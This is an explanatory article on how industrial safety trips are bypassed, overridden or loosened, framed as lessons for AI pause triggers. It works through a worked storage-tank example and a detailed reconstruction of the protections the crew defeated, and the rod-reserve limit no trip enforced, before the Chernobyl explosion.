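# Disabled and bypassed safety trips at Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and chemical plants, and what they mean for AI pause triggers

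## What a safety trip is and how one can be defeated

A safety trip is a device that automatically stops a dangerous process when a measured quantity passes a set limit. Nuclear reactors, refineries, chemical works and offshore platforms all depend on trips, as does a kettle that switches itself off when it boils dry. Most trips rarely act, but they interrupt production when they do, and they sometimes act when nothing is wrong. The people who run a plant therefore have reasons to switch a trip off, change its limit or stop it before it finishes. Several well-known industrial accidents happened at plants where somebody had done one of these things, though whether that caused the accident is often disputed.

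An AI pause trigger is a stated condition under which an AI developer or a government would slow or stop development. Like a plant's safety trip, it sets a limit in advance for a moment when the people in charge will have strong reasons to carry on, and those same people may be able to lift the limit.

### A tank with a trip

Suppose a pump is filling a 10-meter-tall storage tank with a flammable solvent, and the level rises 20 centimeters a minute. At 10 meters the solvent runs over the rim, where any spark can light it. The operator wants 8 meters in the tank. If the level reaches 9 meters, a trip shuts the inlet valve.

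The trip has a sensor that measures the level, a logic unit that compares the reading with the setpoint (the value at which the trip acts, 9 meters in this case), and an actuator that moves the valve. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes the same chain for pressure in a tank. Designers often use electric power to hold the valve open against a spring, so that the valve closes if the cable is cut or the power fails. Engineers call such a device fail-safe. The drawback, Lundteigen points out, is false trips, because a loose cable also stops the filling.

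Why 9 meters and not 9.9? The sensor may read low, say by 10 centimeters. The logic and the valve need time, say half a minute, and in that time the level gains another 10 centimeters. In general, let L be the level at which damage begins, r the fastest rate of rise, t the time between the reading crossing the setpoint and the valve closing, and e the largest error of the sensor. The setpoint S then has to satisfy

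S ≤ L − r × t − e

which for the tank gives 10 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 9.8 meters. A setpoint of 9 leaves 80 centimeters to spare for whatever nobody put into the sum, such as a second pump or a sticky valve.

US nuclear regulations require the same gap. *Technical specifications*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), requires reactors to have "safety limits", which protect the physical barriers that hold radioactivity in. Where an automatic device guards one of these limits, the plant must set the device to correct the problem before the reactor reaches the limit.

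### Controllers, alarms, interlocks and written limits

Other things on the same tank look like trips and do different work.

An ordinary controller stops the pump at 8 meters on every fill. *Functional safety* (2016), the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) standard for the process industry, defines the basic control system as the one that makes the plant run as desired but performs no safety function that the standard would grade. Because the controller works every day, somebody soon notices when it breaks.

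An alarm leaves the action to a person. ONR's *Glossary of terms*, a 2026 draft from Britain's nuclear regulator, defines it as an automatic visual or audible indication that a condition has reached a pre-set limit. If a horn sounds when the tank reaches 8.5 meters, the operator has two and a half minutes to stop the pump before the trip does. HSE, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the right action about one time in ten. With exceptional care over training, instructions and alarm design, it assumes a failure rate of one in a hundred at best.

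An interlock prevents a step until a stated condition holds. For example, it can keep a pump from starting while the drain valve is open. According to HSE, an interlock resets itself as soon as the condition is met, whereas a trip should normally stay tripped until somebody resets it, which gives that person a reason to investigate. Usage is loose, however, and the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* also applies "interlock" to an automatic response to an out-of-limit condition, which is effectively a trip.

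A written limit is a rule in a manual or license. US reactors, for example, have "limiting conditions for operation", which set the minimum equipment performance needed for safe operation. When a plant falls below one, the licensee must shut down the reactor or take a remedy the license permits. A written limit can be legally binding, but it depends on a person to carry it out.

HSE's figures allow a rough estimate of how much each layer reduces the risk of an overflow. For a control system not built to safety standards, HSE accepts no claim better than one failure in 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. Suppose the tank's controller is that good, and each failure lets the level rise past 8 meters. If the horn and the operator catch nine out of ten of these failures, the level gets past both about once in 110 years. Adding a trip that fails once in a hundred demands, the weak end of the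 second of the four reliability grades in Lundteigen's table, reduces overflows to about one in 11,000 years.

Removing the trip brings the figure back down to 110 years, but on almost every working day the operators see exactly what they saw before. Many dangerous faults in trips are hidden in the same way, so plants have to test their trips at intervals.

The calculation is also valid only if the layers fail independently. If the controller, horn and trip all read the same sensor and it sticks at 7 meters, the pump keeps running, the horn stays silent and the trip never acts. HSE therefore asks for protective systems that are sufficiently independent of the control system and of each other.

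### Ways of defeating a trip

Defeat is the general word for anything people do, or leave undone, that keeps a trip from doing its job. On the tank it can take these forms:

- *Bypass* makes a trip or interlock unable to act, before any demand on it comes. A technician clips a wire across the terminals of the level switch, and the logic unit registers a safe level whatever the solvent is doing.
- *A loosened setpoint* leaves the trip working and moves the value at which it acts. An engineer raises the setting from 9 meters to 9.9, and if the sensor reads low the valve closes after the solvent has started over the rim.
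- *Override* stops or reduces a safety action after it has started. The trip has shut the valve, and the operator, sure that there is room left, opens it again.
- *A device left out of service* is nobody's decision, or nobody's recent one. A crew closes the small valve between tank and sensor in order to clean the sensor, and goes home without reopening it.
- *Disbelief of a true reading* changes no equipment at all. The gauge shows 9.3 meters, and the operator, who saw it stick last month, puts the number down to the gauge.

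When operators disbelieve a warning, they defeat the protections that rely on a person to act, namely alarms and written limits. Disbelief alone cannot stop an automatic valve from closing, but it can give an operator a reason to override the system. Trusting a false reading can be just as damaging. If a panel lamp shows only that the logic unit has sent the command to close, it will look normal even when the valve is jammed open. HSE asks that protection systems indicate both that a demand occurred and that the necessary actions followed.

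Industry does not distinguish bypass from override. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, has a single glossary entry for "override, bypass, inhibit", and IEC's definition of bypass covers any action or facility that prevents a safety system from carrying out its function. The two are still worth separating by timing. People usually bypass a trip on a quiet day, when they have time to ask permission and arrange a substitute, but they override a safety action during an upset, acting on a theory about what is going wrong that may be mistaken.

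Bypassing a trip is not necessarily reckless. AIChE's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2021) lists ordinary reasons for doing it, including scheduled testing, repair, running with a failed instrument, and start-up. For example, a trip that stops a pump when flow is too low has to be bypassed at start-up, because a pump at rest has no flow. In the tank example, the trip already fails once in a hundred demands, and bypassing it for one day a year adds a modest 1 in 365 to that. This estimate assumes the trip is no more likely to be needed on that day than on any other, which is not a safe assumption for start-ups and tests. If everybody forgets the bypass and it stays in place, the trip's entire hundredfold reduction in risk is lost.

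Loosening a setpoint can also be harmless or disastrous, depending on how much margin is left. A trip set at 9.4 meters still satisfies the inequality and prevents the tank from overflowing, but one set at 9.9 meters does not.

Breaking a safety limit can look like defeating a trip even when no trip enforces the limit. Suppose the solvent must stay below 30 °C while the pump runs. A thermometer hangs on the tank and the manual tells the operator to stop filling above that temperature, but the thermometer isn't wired to the valve. An operator who fills at 35 °C has broken a rule but has not defeated a trip, and locking every bypass switch in the plant would not have stopped them. At Chernobyl the reserve of control-rod effect had a limit of this kind. A computer needed 10 to 15 minutes to work out the reserve, and according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident*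 (1992), it served as guidance for the operators.

### Shutting a reactor down and cooling it

For the tank, stopping is enough. Once the valve has closed, the solvent sits there. Reactors are less obliging.

A reactor makes heat by fission. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases heat and two or three new neutrons, some of which split other nuclei in a chain reaction. The power holds steady if each fission causes exactly one more on average, rises if it causes more than one, and falls if it causes fewer. Reactivity measures how far a core is from the balance that keeps power steady. It is positive when the power tends to rise and negative when it tends to fall.

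Control rods contain a material, such as boron or hafnium, that absorbs neutrons. Operators lower them to reduce reactivity and raise them to increase it. A scram is an emergency shutdown that drives all the rods into the core. The IAEA explains that reactivity also changes with the share of steam bubbles in the cooling water, and that more steam can lower or raise it depending on the reactor's design.

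A scram normally ends the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the fragments of the split nuclei are radioactive and release energy as they decay. The control rods cannot stop this decay. In the first moments, the decay heat is about 6 percent of the heat at full power. For a core that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is 180 megawatts, enough to turn about 80 kilograms of boiling water into steam every second. The decay heat falls quickly at first and then slowly, and Lundteigen writes that a reactor often needs cooling for a week or more after shutdown. Without cooling, the water boils off, and the fuel overheats and can melt. ONR therefore counts a plant as having reached a "stable, safe state" only when the chain reaction can no longer sustain itself, the heat is being removed, and releases of radioactivity are limited.

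So a reactor needs two kinds of protection, and they can be defeated in different ways. Shutdown is a single, very quick act that gives an operator little time to interfere, so the usual threat is a bypass beforehand. Cooling after shutdown typically takes pumps, water and electricity for hours, and someone can turn the flow down at any point in that time.

### Three questions for every case

Accounts of accidents tend to conflate three questions about a defeated trip: whether the defeat was allowed, whether it caused the harm, and who had the power to do it. The answer to one often doesn't settle the others.

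Permission to defeat a trip can come from a manual, a supervisor's signature or the approved program for a test. AIChE lists three formal ways to authorize a temporary bypass: a work permit, a procedure approved in advance, and a "management of change" review, which treats the bypass as a modification of the plant. Defeating a trip with permission can still lead to disaster if whoever gave the permission misjudged the risk.

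To find out whether defeating the trip caused the harm, investigators can ask whether the harm would still have happened with the trip working. Suppose a truck backs into the tank and splits it open at a level of 5 meters while the technician's wire is still clipped across the level switch. The bypass broke the rules but did not cause the spill, because the level never came near the setpoint. If the tank instead overflows with the wire in place, but the inlet valve had rusted open months earlier, a working trip would not have stopped the overflow either, because the valve could not close.

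Who controls a trip depends partly on its hardware. Anyone with a few centimeters of wire can bypass the tank's level switch. If the bypass needs a key, only someone with the key can use it, and if the setpoint is in software, only someone with the password can change it. Any operator can breach a written limit. Someone must also decide when the process may restart after a trip, and for the tank that is probably the person whose work the trip interrupted. When a US reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, authorizes it.

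## Protections switched off with permission at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. In the half-day before, the crew had bypassed or loosened four of the reactor's protections. The first official account called these acts violations that helped to cause the disaster, but the crew turned out to have had permission for most of them. None of the four now appears to have been decisive, although by 1992 nobody had done the calculation needed to settle the question for one of them.

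### The test and the first account

Unit 4 was an RBMK-1000, a Soviet reactor type that boils water in about 1,660 vertical tubes running through a block of graphite. Pumps push the water up the tubes, and the resulting mixture of water and steam flows from the top into long horizontal tanks called steam drums. From there, the steam goes to two turbines and the water returns to the pumps. At full power the reactor produced 3,200 megawatts of heat.

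If the plant lost its outside electricity supply, the cooling pumps would have to wait for diesel generators to start. The designers had proposed powering the pumps in the meantime from a turbine that was still spinning after its steam had stopped, but Unit 4 went into service in December 1983 without being tested this way. Tests at the station in 1982 and later showed that the voltage fell too quickly. The staff planned another test for the start of a maintenance shutdown, with the reactor producing 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat.

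The crew began lowering the power soon after 01:00 on 25 April. At 14:00 the grid controller in Kiev asked them to keep supplying electricity, so the unit stayed at half power until 23:10. At 00:28 on 26 April the power collapsed to about 30 megawatts, and the crew could raise it only to 200 megawatts. At 01:23:04 they shut off the steam to the turbine that was still running, and the test started. Thirty-six seconds later an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for a reason investigators never established, and within seconds a power surge wrecked the reactor.

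Four months later, Soviet scientists told a meeting in Vienna that the prime cause was an "extremely improbable combination of violations" by the staff. Within a week of the meeting, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), whose experts advise the head of the IAEA, wrote the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1. INSAG accepted the Soviet account and wrote of "wilful violations of procedure". It believed the crew had isolated the emergency cooling and disabled the reactor trips on drum water level, on steam pressure and on the loss of both turbines, leaving only the trips on high power and on a fast rise in power.

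In 1991 a commission led by Nikolai Shteynberg, working for the Soviet safety regulator, reported on what the plant's rulebooks had allowed. INSAG reprinted the commission's report in INSAG-7, its revised account, which the IAEA published in 1992. The table gives the later findings. The "switching rules" in it are a plant document on when staff could reset or block protections.

| Protection | What it guarded against | What the crew did | Permission | Effect on the accident |
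|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | An uncooled core after a pipe break | Closed its hand valves at 14:00 on 25 April | Chief engineer's approval and a step in the test program; the commission still found a breach of the operating procedures | None; no signal called for it |
| Steam-drum water level | The pumps running short of water | Left the setpoint at −1100 mm when low power called for −600 mm | None; breach of section 9 of the switching rules | None, according to INSAG and the commission, but without a calculation |
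| Steam-drum pressure | A fall in pressure, which makes more water boil | Moved the setpoint from 55 to 50 kgf/cm² at 00:36:24 on 26 April | Staff could choose either value under section 12 | None |
| Loss of both turbines | A reactor running on with no turbine to take its steam | Blocked the trip at 00:43:27 on 26 April | Section 1, for a turbine load below 100 megawatts of electricity | Probably none; a live trip would have scrammed the reactor 36 seconds sooner |

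### The trip that "would have saved the reactor"

The turbine trip mattered most in 1986. It was designed to scram the reactor when the steam valves of both turbines were shut. The crew had already stopped one turbine at 13:05 on 25 April, so shutting the other's valves to begin the test would have scrammed the reactor at once. According to INSAG's account in the 1986 IAEA report, the crew blocked this trip at 01:23:04, the second the test began, to keep the reactor running so they could repeat the test if it failed. INSAG wrote, "This trip would have saved the reactor."

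The crew blocked the trip at 00:43:27 (one annex to the 1992 IAEA report has 00:43:37), some 40 minutes before the test, and not at the time reported. They were then taking the second turbine off the grid to measure its vibration. The test program did not include that measurement, but with one turbine already stopped, the reactor would have shut down if they had not blocked the trip. The switching rules provided for the block whenever the turbine was producing less than 100 megawatts of electricity. INSAG later accepted that normal procedures required it at such low power, and Shteynberg's commission wrote that nobody could blame the staff for it.

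The claim that the trip would have saved the reactor was abandoned for a different reason. The trip could only order a scram. By 1992 INSAG knew that, because of a design fault in this reactor's control rods, a scram with nearly all of them withdrawn could add reactivity for the first few seconds before reducing it. An active trip would have ordered the scram at 01:23:04, before the operator ordered it by hand at 01:23:40. INSAG concluded that this might well have destroyed the reactor sooner. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, says the only likely effect of blocking the trip was a delay of 39 seconds, though the recorded times are 36 seconds apart.

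Shteynberg's commission found little sign that the reactor was much safer to scram at the start of the test than at the end, so those 36 seconds may not have made the difference. While the turbine ran down, the flow of cooling water fell by 10 to 15 percent, the extra steam added negligible reactivity, and the power did not rise. (In 1986 INSAG, relying on Soviet calculations, had the power rising slowly from about 01:23:31.) The commission thought that a scram had been liable to damage the core since about 00:30, 13 minutes before the crew blocked the trip, but said that further studies would have to confirm this.

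INSAG was also cautious, saying that the old claim "seems not to be valid", and it had reason to be. Another group of Soviet experts, under Armen Abagyan, simulated the scram with three computer models. The models gave peak powers from 3.5 to about 80 times the starting level, and none reproduced the alarms that the plant's instruments recorded three seconds after the operator pressed the button. Some analysts still think that steam forming as the pumps slowed set off the surge, and that the scram came on top of it. If they are right, a scram at 01:23:04 might have gone better than the one at 01:23:40. But it would have used the same rods from the same positions, and INSAG no longer had any basis for saying that it would have been safe.

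Nobody had disabled or altered the trips on high power and on a fast rise in power, and both acted at 01:23:43. By then the rods had been moving for three seconds, so these trips could only trigger a scram that was already under way.

### Water level and steam pressure

The steam drums supply the pumps that feed the core, so a low water level in the drums is a warning that the core may soon run short of water. The plant had two setpoints for low water level, 600 and 1,100 millimeters below the zero of the gauge. The switching rules required the staff to select a full shutdown at −600 when the reactor went down to low power, but they left the protection at −1100. This is a loosened setpoint in the terms used for the storage tank, though an unusual one, because the staff failed to tighten the setpoint rather than moving it.

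According to the timeline by Abagyan's group, the water level fell below −600 at 00:34:03 and did so five more times, the last at 01:18:52. With the prescribed setting, the first drop would have scrammed the reactor 49 minutes before the test began.

INSAG and the commission both concluded that the wrong setting did not affect the accident. The commission's view that a scram was already dangerous from 00:30 would support this conclusion, since 00:34 falls just inside that period. But the commission wanted further studies to confirm that view, and it wrote that nobody had calculated how the distribution of power in the core changed between the collapse at 00:28 and the explosion. A scram at 00:34, with the reactor barely above 1 percent of full power, might have shut it down safely or caused the same surge 49 minutes earlier. The conclusion that the protection's setting had no effect is therefore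 less well supported than the same conclusion about the other three protections.

The 1992 IAEA report is also inconsistent about what happened. In its main text, INSAG first writes that the operators were "technically in violation" over the drum level, and later that disabling this trip would have been allowable but "did not occur". The two passages can be reconciled if "disabling" means removing all protection, because the trip at −1100 stayed active all night. In the annex, Shteynberg's commission lists the setting among the violations. INSAG's softer view rests partly on a confusion between water level and steam pressure. It quotes the commission as clearing the staff of blame, but the quoted sentence is about steam pressure, and the time it gives for the change in the level protection, 00:36, is when the crew moved the pressure setpoint. Nuclear Engineering International also reports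 that the crew disabled a level trip at 00:36. The commission's account is better because it cites the rule and fits the recorded water levels.

The steam-pressure protection shut off the turbine if pressure in the drums fell from its normal level of about 70 kgf/cm² (roughly 70 atmospheres) to the setpoint. The turbine then stopped drawing steam, which let the pressure recover. The protection did not shut down the reactor, although INSAG had counted it among the reactor's trips in 1986. The staff were free to choose a setpoint of 50 kgf/cm² instead of 55.

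The commission criticized the design much more strongly. When the turbine was producing less than 100 megawatts, the reactor had no protection against falling pressure, which was a far more serious problem than a change of 5 kgf/cm² in a turbine setting. A drop in pressure makes more of the water boil, and in this reactor more steam meant more reactivity. A relief valve stuck open could therefore have set off a runaway reaction even if the crew had obeyed every rule about the control rods.

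### Eleven hours without emergency cooling

The emergency core cooling system floods the core if a large pipe breaks. The crew closed its hand valves at 14:00 on 25 April so that the system could not start by accident and send water into the circuit during the test. The test programs of 1984 and 1985 included the same step. Soviet experts told INSAG in 1986 that the test did not require it.

It is less clear who could authorise isolating the emergency core cooling system than who could authorise blocking the turbine trip. The switching rules let the chief engineer turn off the system's automatic start, and he had approved its isolation for the test. In 1992 INSAG considered his approval sufficient. Shteynberg's commission cited the operating procedures, which required the system to be ready once the cooling circuit was hotter than 100 °C, and counted the complete isolation as a violation.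 The investigators also disagreed about whether the test as a whole needed outside approval. According to the commission, the regulations of the time did not oblige the plant's managers to clear such a test with the designers or the regulator. Abagyan's group cited plant procedures that required clearance from the state nuclear safety committee for any change with implications for safety. INSAG had written in the 1986 IAEA report that even the station's own safety group had not formally approved the test.

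All the investigators agree that isolating the emergency cooling system, whether or not the rules allowed it, had no effect on the explosion. The instruments recorded no signal to start emergency cooling, because the sensors that would have triggered it were in the sealed rooms around the large pipes, while the tubes burst inside the core. The system would therefore have stayed idle even with its valves open. In 1986 INSAG thought that the system might have been useful after the explosion, but the commission rejected the suggestion that isolating it had deprived the crew of a chance to limit the damage.

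INSAG nevertheless made this bypass its main evidence about attitudes. The chief engineer had approved it for a test, but the crew kept generating electricity with the valves shut after the call from Kiev postponed the test. INSAG says this lasted about 11 hours at half power, but the timelines in its annexes show the unit at half power for nine of those hours and at falling or very low power for the rest. If a pipe had broken that afternoon, the core would have been producing some 1,600 megawatts of heat, and someone would have had to open the valves by hand before emergency cooling could reach it.

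INSAG considered the long run at half power a violation because nobody had planned it as part of the test. Although the group had just withdrawn most of its charges about bypasses, it still wrote that the plant had "regarded rather lightly" the disabling of reactor protection. INSAG was right to direct this criticism at the operating procedures as well as the operators. The procedures had made the bypass routine, and the approval apparently had no time limit that would have ended it when the test was postponed.

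### Jumper wires and hand-switched setpoints

According to the 1992 IAEA report, operators at Unit 4 could disable safety systems, bypass automatic scrams and suppress alarms, ordinarily by connecting jumper wires to terminals within easy reach. The procedures allowed this in some circumstances, but the wires worked equally well when a bypass was forbidden. Only the operator's knowledge of the rules distinguished a permitted bypass from a forbidden one. After the accident, the Soviet authorities introduced a system that requires two keys.

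Shteynberg's commission found from the design papers that the designers had deliberately left operators to switch the setpoints by hand. When an RBMK lost a major piece of equipment, its protection system usually made a controlled cut in power and kept the unit running at a lower level instead of scramming the reactor. During such a cut, the water in the steam drums normally fell to −600. If the protection had switched automatically to the low-power setting as power fell, it would have turned these partial cuts into complete shutdowns. A 1983 design document therefore ruled out automatic switching and required the operator to change the setpoints with a key when the alarms came on.

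The designers had serious reasons for this approach. An earlier design document explained that RBMK stations supplied a large share of the power on their grids, so the usual practice of rapid shutdown on any emergency signal was unacceptable. Each needless shutdown would have deprived customers of a large amount of electricity. INSAG had also noted, in the 1986 IAEA report, that the designers of the time assumed operators were more reliable than automatic circuits. The commission replied that engineers could have built an automatic solution that met the needs of both safety and continued running. When the two conflicted, it wrote, the designers used to choose continued running and hand the protective function to the operator, in whose reliability they had "deep faith".

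As Unit 4 came down to low power, the rules called for the staff to block the turbine trip, which kept the reactor running, and to tighten the water-level trip, which could stop it. They did only the first. INSAG's explanation in 1986 was that the crew did not want swings in level and pressure to halt the test. That is plausible, because by 00:34 the water level was already past −600, and turning the key to tighten the trip would have shut the reactor down immediately. But the commission found no note about the setpoint in the operating logs, so no written record shows that anyone decided to leave it unchanged. The crew may instead have been overloaded. An RBMK operator at low power could have to make up to 1,000 control movements an hour, and this crew had just lost nearly all the reactor's power and were trying to restore it. The surviving evidence fits either explanation.

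### How the blame moved

INSAG warned in 1986 that a report written so quickly was unlikely to be correct in every detail. It had learned the plant's rules from the Soviet delegation and later acknowledged that it had lacked the evidence to examine them.

Soviet officials had heard other explanations well before Vienna. On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, who headed a group on RBMK safety at the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy in Moscow, wrote to the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov. Volkov blamed the design of the core and a poor understanding of its physics, not the staff. A few days later he wrote to the country's leaders. In June Aleksandrov chaired two meetings of a government science council that set the Soviet position for Vienna. According to Shteynberg's commission, the meetings reduced the causes "exclusively to personnel errors".

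The commission listed four kinds of violation by the crew: running with too small a reserve of control-rod effect, isolating the emergency cooling completely, leaving the drum-level setpoint unchanged, and pushing too much water through some of the pumps. It held that the staff's mistakes had started the accident and that the design had made it a catastrophe. But it found that the bypasses and setpoints neither caused the accident nor affected its scale. Abagyan's group, which included the heads of the Kurchatov Institute and of the institute that designed the reactor, also named the reactor's physics and control rods among the main causes, along with the unauthorized state into which the crew had brought it.

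Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer for operations who supervised the test, defended the operators against the 1986 account. According to Nuclear Engineering International, his writings and those of Valery Legasov, who had led the Soviet delegation in Vienna, were among the publications that showed the charge against the operators to be "very far from the truth". The magazine judges that the crew made the reactor dangerously unstable but broke no vital operating principle, because nobody had laid any down.

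Dyatlov also wrote privately to INSAG, which had attributed the collapse in power at 00:28 to an operator's error, and said that the control system had not worked properly. INSAG withdrew that attribution, citing his letter alongside the commission's report. The commission described the cause as unknown in one place, and in another faulted the control engineer for correcting the imbalance too slowly. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in blaming the equipment. The commission's reading of the rulebooks supports the general complaint that the 1986 account wronged the operators, but it does not establish what caused the collapse in power.

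In its 1992 IAEA report, INSAG shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design and the Soviet regulators, but it did not clear the crew. It still called critical actions of the operators "most ill judged", namely pulling nearly all the control rods out of the core and changing the test on the spot, neither of which required bypassing a trip.

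## Chernobyl's safety limit that no trip enforced

Twice in the last day, the crew raised so many control rods that the reactor fell below its minimum operating reactivity margin, the reserve of control-rod effect that the plant's rules required. The plant had no alarm or trip for this limit, and nobody had told the operators that a scram's effectiveness depended on it.

### What the margin counts

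Unit 4 had 211 control rods, and at any moment some were fully raised, some fully lowered and some partway. The margin is the reactivity the core would gain if the operators raised all of them, expressed as a number of standard rods. A margin of 30 can come from a larger number of partly lowered rods. According to the report by Shteynberg's commission, which the IAEA reprinted in 1992, 100 rods each lowered 1.4 meters into the 7-meter core would give a margin of about 30.

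Operators use up the margin as they run the reactor. When something in the core absorbs more neutrons, they raise control rods to hold the power steady, which leaves less rod to raise next time.

The operating procedures called for a margin of 26 to 30 rods in steady running at full power. Below 26, the crew needed the chief engineer's permission to continue. At 15, they had to shut the reactor down immediately. But the procedures left the margin off their list of important quantities to control at all power levels, and the chapter on planned shutdowns, which covered the crew's work on 25 April, did not require them to monitor it. A design document for the station's later units set the minimum at 10.

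The control desk had no dial for the margin. A computer about 50 meters away calculated it from some 4,000 readings, which took 10 to 15 minutes according to INSAG, or about five by Dyatlov's estimate. To work it out by hand, an operator had to read the depth of each partly lowered rod, correct for an uneven scale and add up the results. The commission thought it unreasonable to expect operators to treat such a number as something they directly controlled. It also found that the lack of any warning signal broke the Soviet nuclear safety rules of 1974.

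Dyatlov wrote in Nuclear Engineering International in 1991 that the limits entered the rules after an accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975, and that RBMK staff everywhere thought they were for evening out the power. The operating procedures treated the margin in the same way. An RBMK core is so large that the chain reaction in one part hardly affects distant parts, so power can build up in one region while the total stays steady. Operators need enough partly lowered rods to even it out. Operators who thought this was the limit's purpose had reason to take it seriously, since uneven power can damage fuel, but no reason to think that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

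### The first breach

The margin stood at 31 rods when the crew began lowering the power early on 25 April. Fission leaves behind iodine that decays into xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons strongly. At steady high power, neutrons destroy the xenon about as fast as it forms. When the power drops, they destroy it more slowly while the iodine keeps decaying, so xenon builds up in the fuel for hours and the operators have to raise rods to compensate. At 07:10, with the reactor at about half power, the computer calculated a margin of 13.2 rods.

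The rule called for an immediate shutdown, but the crew kept the reactor running, and the commission found them in breach from about 07:00 to 13:30. It assumed the breach was deliberate. The operator's log shows that the crew had a reason to doubt the program's figure for the margin, because the program had left out 12 rods belonging to the automatic power controllers. Without a clear reading, they chose the interpretation that let them carry on. Dyatlov argued that the margin was at least 15 with these rods included. The commission agreed that the program was unreliable and noted that no instruction told the staff what to do in that case, but it still counted a violation.

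This breach had no effect on the accident. The xenon passed its peak, and the margin recovered to 16.8 rods at 15:20 and 26 at 23:10.

According to Dyatlov, the grid controller had asked for the delay that afternoon because another power station was late starting up. INSAG traced the reactor's later instability partly to the long run at half power, but the recorded margins suggest the delay did not make the xenon problem worse. If the crew had reduced power to the test level in the afternoon, they would have started with about 17 rods in reserve instead of 26. The delay did move the test to the night shift, which took over at midnight.

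### From 700 megawatts to 200

The program for the turbine test required a thermal power of at least 700 megawatts. Dyatlov, who drew up the program, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995 that the figure had no basis in reactor safety. The crew had expected to check the main steam safety valves before the test, which takes a lot of steam, so he specified the power needed for that. In 1986 INSAG reported, based on statements by Soviet experts, that sustained operation below 700 megawatts was banned. It later learned that no such ban existed, though it thought there should have been one.

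By Dyatlov's account, the reactor was producing 760 megawatts at midnight with a margin of 24 rods. Power collapsed at 00:28 while the operator was switching from one automatic control system to another. Xenon began to build up again, and the crew raised more rods to bring the power up to 200 megawatts, where it steadied at about 01:00.

It is unclear whether the rules allowed the crew to raise the power again. After a brief shutdown from below half power, the procedures permitted a return to power only if the margin beforehand had been at least 30 rods, and it had been 24. The procedures defined a brief shutdown as a fall to zero power but did not specify neutron or thermal power. The instrument that recorded neutrons read zero for about five minutes, while the one calibrated to heat never went below 30 megawatts. The commission concluded that the crew had broken the procedures by the first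 measure and complied with them by the second. Dyatlov treated the event as a partial reduction in power, after which the crew could raise it again.

They then decided to run the test at 200 megawatts. INSAG wrote that the operators could not reach 700 and "did not stop and think" before changing the test to suit the conditions. It held that they should have halted the test until the change had been evaluated through a process planned in advance. Dyatlov replied that he had chosen 200 because it was enough for the test and the regulations allowed it. He said the crew could have gone higher, since a rise in power in this reactor tended to cause a further rise. A later calculation found that only about eight rods' worth of margin remained, which makes INSAG's version more likely because it left the crew little room to raise power. INSAG's criticism holds in either case, since nobody independent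 reviewed the change before the crew acted on it.

Legasov told the Vienna meeting that the operators had felt under extreme pressure to finish the test that night because they would otherwise have to wait a full year for another chance. A wait of that length is plausible, since the staff had tied the test to a maintenance shutdown. Dyatlov's two articles do not mention it. He described a quiet control room and a briefing at which everyone had agreed to shut down the reactor by hand once the turbine began to slow. If he is right, INSAG was wrong to suppose in 1986 that the crew were keeping the reactor running for a second attempt.

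Neither man was a neutral witness. Legasov had not been at the plant that night, and the Soviet account he presented left out the fault in the control rods. Dyatlov had spent almost four years in prison after the accident. The commission blamed a long-standing habit of reaching the set goal at all costs. That finding supports Legasov's general picture of the staff, but it does not show that anybody in the control room was worrying about the following year.

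### How a low margin turned the scram around

A low margin was dangerous in the RBMK mainly because of the design of the control rods. A low margin also slightly worsened the effect of steam on the chain reaction.

More steam increases reactivity in an RBMK because the graphite slows the neutrons so that they can split more uranium, while the cooling water mainly absorbs them. The extra reactivity raises the power, which boils more water. This loop is stronger at low power, because a given rise in power adds much more steam by volume than at full power. On the night of the accident, the water was also entering the core only about 3 °C below its boiling point.

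Physicists compare reactivity with a threshold called β, about half a percent in this reactor. Below β, the chain reaction depends on the small share of neutrons that emerge seconds after fission, so power grows slowly enough for control rods to keep up. Above β, it no longer depends on them, and power can multiply many times within a second. Turning all the cooling water in the core to steam added about 5β of reactivity.

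INSAG wrote that a low margin had an "extreme effect" on this feedback. With fewer rods in the core, the water absorbs a larger share of the neutrons, so losing it has a larger effect, a point also made in the timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. Citing an article by the physicist N. Laletin, Dyatlov calculated that having 8 rods instead of 15 added 0.14 percentage points to a steam effect that was already 2.5 to 3 percent. The commission's data support him, because RBMKs with a permitted margin of 26 to 30 rods had shown a steam effect close to 5β, at least above half power. The reactor was already unstable because of this feedback, and the low margin made it only slightly more so.

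The control rods were a bigger problem. Each had an upper section that absorbed neutrons and a 4.5-meter graphite section, called a displacer, that hung 1.25 meters below it. The rods moved in channels full of water, and when a rod was raised, the displacer took the place of water that would otherwise have absorbed neutrons. When the rod was fully raised, the displacer sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 meters of water above it and the same below.

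A scram drove the rod down from that position at 0.4 meters a second, so the full journey took 18 seconds. The absorbing section reduced reactivity as it entered the top of the core, but at the bottom the graphite pushed out the water, which increased reactivity. The water column took about three seconds to clear. A rod that started well inside the core did not have this fault, because its graphite had already displaced the water beneath it and its absorbing section was in a region with many neutrons.

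The margin was therefore a rough measure of how many rods were in a position to help. The commission cites calculations, made after the accident, showing that the scram weakened as the margin fell. With a margin of about 30 rods, it cut reactivity strongly. With about 15, it removed less than 1β in the first six seconds, and with 7 it *added* reactivity for the first eight seconds. At 01:22:30, just before the test began, the margin was about eight rods, but nobody knew this until engineers at another plant processed the recorded data after the accident.

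Even keeping the required 15 equivalent rods did not guarantee an effective scram, because different rod arrangements can add up to the same margin. INSAG wrote that the staff appeared to believe 15 equivalent rods were enough whatever their positions, which it called "far from true".

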